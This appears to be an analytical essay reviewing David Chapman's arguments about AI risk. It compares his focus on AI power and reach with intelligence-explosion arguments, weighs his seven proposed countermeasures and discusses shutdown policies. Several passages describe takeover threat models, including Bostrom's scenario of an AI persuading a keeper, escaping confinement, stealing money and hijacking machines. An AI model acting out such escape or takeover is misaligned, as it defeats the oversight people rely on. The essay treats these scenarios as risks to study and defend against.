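A system that has only a small effect on each person can still be powerful if it reaches enough people. If a recommender with three billion users made one in a hundred of them change sides on some question, 30 million people would switch. A brilliant speaker who won over one in five of a thousand listeners would change 200 minds. The recommender would have that much effect only if nobody pushed back, but rival companies, parties and newspapers all would.

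### A brilliant system and a mindless one

Chapman also disagrees with the writers he is answering about how to weigh skill against reach. They might disagree, for example, about which is more dangerous: a system far more intelligent than any person that runs on an isolated computer, or a recommender that understands nothing but chooses what three billion people see every day.

| | If intelligence is the main danger | If power is the main danger |
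|---|---|---|
| Brilliant system with no access to the world | Extremely dangerous, because it will probably find a way out | Harmless until someone or something gives it access |
| Mindless recommender reaching billions | Possibly harmful to society, but no threat of takeover | Dangerous already, even if it never becomes more intelligent |

Chapman's framing accounts for the recommender better than the intelligence-explosion argument, which barely covers it. His framing is weaker on the isolated system. A machine is harmless if nobody reads its output, but it is also useless, so its owners will want to read the output. The machine then has some power over at least one person, and in Bostrom's scenario the AI only has to persuade one keeper.

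Today's AI companies do not try to keep their systems isolated. According to The Argument, companies want to hire "AI employees" that can act independently in every way human employees can. An AI bookkeeper, for example, would need access to the company's accounts. That access may let it spend the company's money without making it any more intelligent.

This is a clear case of power that comes from access, as Chapman would expect. But a company would grant that access only because the system is competent enough to be useful. Few companies would have given a chatbot from 2020 access to their accounts. A more intelligent system can therefore gain more power simply because people give it more, and Chapman's argument about chimpanzees doesn't rule this out.

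Kulveit, Douglas, Ammann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that states and companies have served human interests partly because they needed people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. As AI replaces people in these roles, that reason weakens, and people could permanently lose their influence without any sudden takeover. *signal boost autumn 2025* (2025), a blogger's list of recommended reading, describes this as a way for even "dumb" AI to take over.

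Kulveit and colleagues agree with Chapman that a disaster does not require a scheming machine. In Chapman's Mooglebook scenario, a recommender AI damages institutions until they stop working, whereas *Gradual Disempowerment* describes institutions that may work extremely well while no longer doing much for people. That would take far more capable AI than a recommender.

### Seven kinds of action

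Chapman's remedy is to protect against "specific harms of specific plausible powers", in the words of Fluidity's notes. He suggests seven kinds of action, variously aimed at the public, computer professionals, AI ethics and safety organisations, funders and governments. A MetaFilter reader's list of them leaves out "Fight DOOM AI with SCIENCE! and ENGINEERING!!", which comes fourth in Arnold's recordings.

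| Action | What Chapman wants | Power it would limit |
|---|---|---|
| End digital surveillance | Eliminate databases of personal information collected online | Profiling, targeting and blackmailing individuals |
| Develop and mandate intrinsic cybersecurity | Make computer systems secure by design and by law | Breaking into computers and whatever they control |
| Mistrust machine learning | Avoid, regulate and replace unreliable AI technology | Making decisions that people have handed over to AI |
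| Fight DOOM AI with science and engineering | Investigate specific risks and build systems that people understand | Abilities that developers have not noticed or cannot control |
| Spurn artificial ideology | Resist the political beliefs that recommenders spread | Recruiting people and setting them against one another |
| Recognise that AI is probably net harmful | Shut down harmful systems instead of hoping to make them safe | Any power that depends on the system staying in use |
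| Create a negative public image for AI | Make AI an embarrassment to the companies that fund it | Growth paid for by those companies |

The surveillance and cybersecurity proposals fit Chapman's principle best, because each removes a resource that many attackers would need. The notes to *Practical Actions You Can Take Against AI Risks, and, End Digital Surveillance* (2023) describe how the US Federal Trade Commission sued the company Kochava for selling data that tracks people at reproductive health clinics and places of worship. Better cybersecurity would also obstruct Bostrom's AI, which has to escape confinement, steal money and hijack machines. People who disagree about superintelligence could still agree on both measures.

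Chapman's proposal to discourage AI funding through bad publicity is less convincing now than when he made it. He argued that most funding for AI research came from the advertising industry, which might mainly want to improve its reputation. If so, bad publicity would remove its reason to fund the research. But OpenAI now sells AI directly to the public, so embarrassment alone would not make the company stop.

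One LessWrong reader particularly liked Chapman's treatment of AI as a consumer hazard that deserves legal and social penalties like those for carcinogens or goods made with slave labour. Consumer protection has a record of success, and people can contribute to it without the skills needed for theoretical work on AI. The same reader thought Chapman was too quick to dismiss alignment theory (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) as overly abstract, but suspected that the dismissal helped win over people who dislike extreme pessimism.

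AI agents give some support to the complaint about alignment. If a user gives an agent access to an email account, better cybersecurity will not keep it out. The user's safety then depends partly on what the agent tries to do with that access, which is a question of alignment.

### Shutting AI down

Chapman also thinks we should shut AI down unless someone can find a specific beneficial path and gain some confidence in taking it. He says that writers on AI have produced a few dozen reasonably detailed and plausible bad scenarios, and none that lead to good outcomes. He makes an exception for "narrow" systems specialised for particular technical tasks, which he considers probably feasible, useful and safe. AlphaFold seems to fit this description.

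A LessWrong reader flatly disagreed that there are no good scenarios, and thought alignment research was still making progress. Counting scenarios gives weak evidence in any case, because a disaster story needs only one plausible chain of events, while a convincing success story needs reasons why none of the many possible disasters happened.

This brings Chapman's policy close to Yudkowsky's, although they start from different fears. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, another semi-outsider review* summarises Yudkowsky and Soares's proposals: international bans on training frontier models, seizure and regulation of the chips that run them, and international surveillance and enforcement, possibly including military deterrence. Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop research that could lead to superintelligence, whereas Chapman wants to stop systems already in use and relies more on regulation,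 public pressure and individual refusal.

Commenters on LessWrong doubted that a ban was achievable. One could imagine the necessary global momentum only after a huge disaster short of extinction. Another saw a collective action problem, in which each developer has reason to keep racing regardless of what would be best for everyone. Both doubts also apply to Yudkowsky's plan.

### Powers that nobody listed

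All of Chapman's narrower measures protect only against powers people have already thought of. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to find better plans than people can, and those plans might use powers nobody has thought of. New powers also appear without superintelligence. Michael Nielsen (2024), a researcher at the Astera Institute, observes that a deeper understanding of the world leads to technologies with more power to damage it as well as to improve it.

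A list of dangerous powers can therefore go badly out of date. Someone who wrote one in 1900 would have included artillery and poison but not nuclear weapons, since nobody discovered nuclear fission until 1938. A superintelligence might make several discoveries of that size before anyone updated the list.

Chapman's closest reply is in a chapter called "A One-Bit Future". According to *Fluidity*'s summary, he argues that stories about superintelligence allow only two futures, one infinitely good and the other infinitely bad. He accepts that either could happen, but thinks people can't reason about such extremes or use them to guide decisions. He thinks messy futures that mix good and bad are probably more likely, and in any case easier to influence.

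He is right that nobody can build a defence against a weapon they know nothing about. But a government could restrict an AI system's computing power, money, network connections and access to laboratories without knowing what it might do with them. Similarly, a bank limits how much a new clerk can withdraw without first listing every possible fraud.

Chapman's shutdown would also protect against powers nobody has listed, because the systems that might have them would not be built. But if people can plan only against powers they can specify, he can justify the shutdown only by the harms he can name. His main example is Mooglebook, and the experimental evidence for its effects is modest so far. He could instead treat ignorance as a reason to stop, but then he would be accepting much of the argument he set out to answer. His introduction suggests that he does accept it, since he writes there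 of AI systems that "a combination of their power with our ignorance is dangerous".
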